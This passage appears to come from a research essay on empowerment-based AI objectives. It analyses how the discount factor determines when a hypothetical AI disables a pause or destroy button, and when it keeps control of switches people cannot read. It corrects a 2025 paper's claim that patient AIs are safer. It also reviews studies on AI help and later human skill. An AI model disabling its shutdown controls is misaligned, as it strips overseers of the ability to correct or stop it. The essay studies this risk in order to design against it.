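With yearly steps, an AI with γ_r = 0.99 would disable the destroy button if it expected people to use it more often than about once in 1,200 years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the limit is about once in 12,000 years. These limits are low even though the AI adds only ten options to the ninety that people would have anyway. A designer who wants a low discount rate therefore has to protect the button some other way, such as by putting it beyond the AI's reach.

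Patience has much less effect on whether the AI disables the pause button. With the same numbers, the AI disables it if people would keep the AI paused more than 10.1% of the time at γ_r = 0.9, or 9.2% at 0.99. The button's benefit and the loss from pauses both recur at every step, so a longer horizon increases both. The benefit starts one step earlier, but this matters less to a more patient AI, so it is slightly more likely to disable the button.

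The 2025 paper appears to contradict this. It gives a level of x below which the AI disables both buttons, and states that this level rises as γ_r falls, so impatient AIs would disable them more often. But the formula counts the possibility that people destroy the AI during a pause and omits the possibility that they destroy it while it is running. The table shows the effect of adding the missing case, for y = 100 and p = q = 1%.

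| γ_r | The AI disables both buttons if people without it have fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 options |
| 0.9 | 47 options |
| 0.99 | 49 options |

With the correction, patience makes disabling more likely in both papers. The correction also makes the 2025 result less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham calculated that, at γ_r = 0.99, the AI would disable both buttons only if people had about one option without the AI. On the corrected figures, it would do so as long as it slightly more than doubled their options.

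An AI can also gain power simply because it is in a hurry. In another of their examples, an AI opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI immediately hands over the ones they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay the next box. If the next box opened only after someone had flipped the remaining switches, the AI would flip them without knowing what people want those switches to do.

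### Does a delay change the AI's preferences?

Heitzig and Potham claim that delays don't change the AI's odds of choosing one action over another. They argue that a delay shifts the scores of all actions by the same number of bits, and the odds depend only on the differences between scores. If this were true in general, even a strongly discounting AI would give distant consequences as much weight as immediate ones.

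The claim holds only if the waiting period adds no penalty, which would require people to have unlimited power while they wait. Suppose a woman has ten options, and the AI chooses between a plan that gives her a hundred options forever and one that leaves her with ten. With η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the total penalties are 1 and 10, a gap of 3.3 bits. If the better plan takes effect only after 100 steps, she has ten options during the wait under both plans, at a penalty of 0.1 per step. The wait adds 6.3 to each total, and discounting shrinks the later penalties to 0.37 and 3.7. The totals become 6.7 and 10, and the gap falls to 0.6 bits.

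| γ_r | Gap without a delay | Gap after 100 steps | Chance of choosing the better plan after the delay, at β_r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 bits | 0.00003 bits | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 bits | 0.6 bits | 88% |
| 0.999 | 3.3 bits | 2.4 bits | 99.98% |

Without the delay, the AI would choose the better plan with odds of 100,000 to 1 in every row. The delay makes an AI with γ_r = 0.9 choose almost at random, even though the better plan has no disadvantage for the woman. Raising β_r from 5 to about 29 would restore the original odds at γ_r = 0.99, but the AI would then also maximise more sharply in all its near-term choices, which a low β_r is meant to prevent.

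The axioms about delay cover only the case where people always have to wait longer for every goal, which would leave the gap at 3.3 bits. They don't protect people from an AI that neglects consequences far in the future.

### Assistants that learn to empower

Heitzig and Potham also trained an AI on a version of their objective. In a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated human from the rest of the grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot wasn't told which square the human wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how the human would behave for each goal, and then which of its own actions increased the human's power.

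In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of steps in which only the last ones increase the human's power. The runs provide little evidence about which γ_r to choose, because they all used 0.99. The human also lost nothing while the robot was away, so the robot never had to choose between helping now and preparing to help later.

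*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a guarantee for its AI assistant, but only for a long horizon. If γ is close enough to 1, the average reward that people obtain can't fall below a level that rises with their empowerment. The proof assumes that people's possible aims are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that people can reach any state given enough time. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with permanent losses of power, which are a main reason for wanting a far-sighted AI.

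The paper's experiments paired the assistant with simulated people. One test used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. In a cramped kitchen, teams scored 91 points on average with the empowering assistant, 69 with a partner that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the human's reward. The main comparisons were between methods rather than values of γ.

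*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measured how often helping one person reduces another's empowerment. It placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated grids where boxes could block the way. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random, in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly between assistants with different objectives, even on identical grids.

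The objective in that study has two separate horizons, much like γ_h and γ_r. One is the number of steps ahead over which the assistant measures a person's influence, and the other is a discount factor that weights later moments. The paper also describes a simpler assistant, from Franzmeyer and colleagues in 2022, that maximises the number of choices open to another agent. Designers of such an assistant still have to decide how far ahead to count those choices.

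Ellis and colleagues used a language model to decide where their coding assistant should stop. During training, the model estimates how predictable each stretch of a program is, and the assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose estimated probability stays above a threshold. In their user study, participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often than the baseline's and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. These results measure immediate help and don't show whether the programmers would later write better or worse code on their own.

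### When a long horizon makes every place look alike

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) varied the horizon in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, but for an agent's own empowerment, not a human's. They first trained agents to seek squares in a grid from which an agent could reach many others, then tested how quickly the agents learned to reach particular goals. In a grid without randomness, a square's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach from it within the horizon. With a horizon of 32 steps, the agent could reach most of the grid from almost anywhere, so nearly all squares had the same score and the agent had little to learn from.

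The agents learned more slowly if the horizon was too short or too long. To fix this, Schneider and colleagues added up empowerment over all horizons and gave longer ones less weight, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each extra step. This worked best, and the results hardly depended on the exact factor, whereas they depended heavily on the length of a single fixed horizon.

The same flattening occurs in Heitzig and Potham's measure when γ_h is close to 1. In a corridor of 21 rooms, each a possible goal, a person in the middle room has 0.7 bits more power than a person at one end when γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, because most rooms are closer. The advantage falls to 0.13 bits at γ_h = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at 0.999.

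This isn't necessarily a fault in an AI that protects human power, because a long horizon hides only the differences that people can undo. Someone at the end of the corridor can walk back, so a patient observer should see little difference between the two positions. If a door locks behind her for good, she loses the rooms on the other side at any γ_h, and a γ_r close to 1 makes that permanent loss count for more.

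Because the flattening comes from γ_h, the designer can lower γ_h to make the AI sensitive to small daily obstacles and still keep γ_r close to 1 for the sake of later generations.

### AI help and later skill

The conflict between present help and later power also appears in experiments with people. In 2024 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in maths practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers scored 127% higher in practice, and most of the later harm disappeared.

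Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among programmers in 2026. They asked 52 people to work with an unfamiliar code library and then tested them on it. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster, so there was little immediate gain to offset the loss.

How much these losses should count depends mainly on how long they last. Suppose a student's marks stand in for her options, the plain chatbot helps her for one year, and η is 1. An AI that doesn't discount should withhold the chatbot if the later loss would last more than 1.6 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the threshold is 1.7 years. The exam and the programming test came soon after the help, so they don't show whether the students and programmers would have caught up within months or stayed behind for years.

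The version with hints suggests that a designer can sometimes avoid the conflict. It raised students' practice marks more than the plain chatbot did and left most of their later ability intact, so an AI would prefer it at almost any discount rate. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition and haven't tested it.

### Testing the discount factor directly

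A small change to the grid with the locked door would show how γ_r affects an AI's choices. Suppose the human has eight squares to choose from only while the robot holds a side door open. If the robot leaves to fetch the key, the human has only four squares for 20 steps and 32 after that. Under the objective with η = 1 and β_r = 5, the robot would leave for the key 94% of the time at γ_r = 0.99, 17% at 0.95 and 5% at 0.9.

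Researchers could train the same robot at each of these values, keeping γ_h fixed so that the human's power at each moment is defined the same way in every run. If the robots didn't behave as predicted, the cause would be the learning method rather than the objective. Trials with people would take longer, because they would have to compare assistants trained with different values of γ_r and test months later what the participants could do without help.
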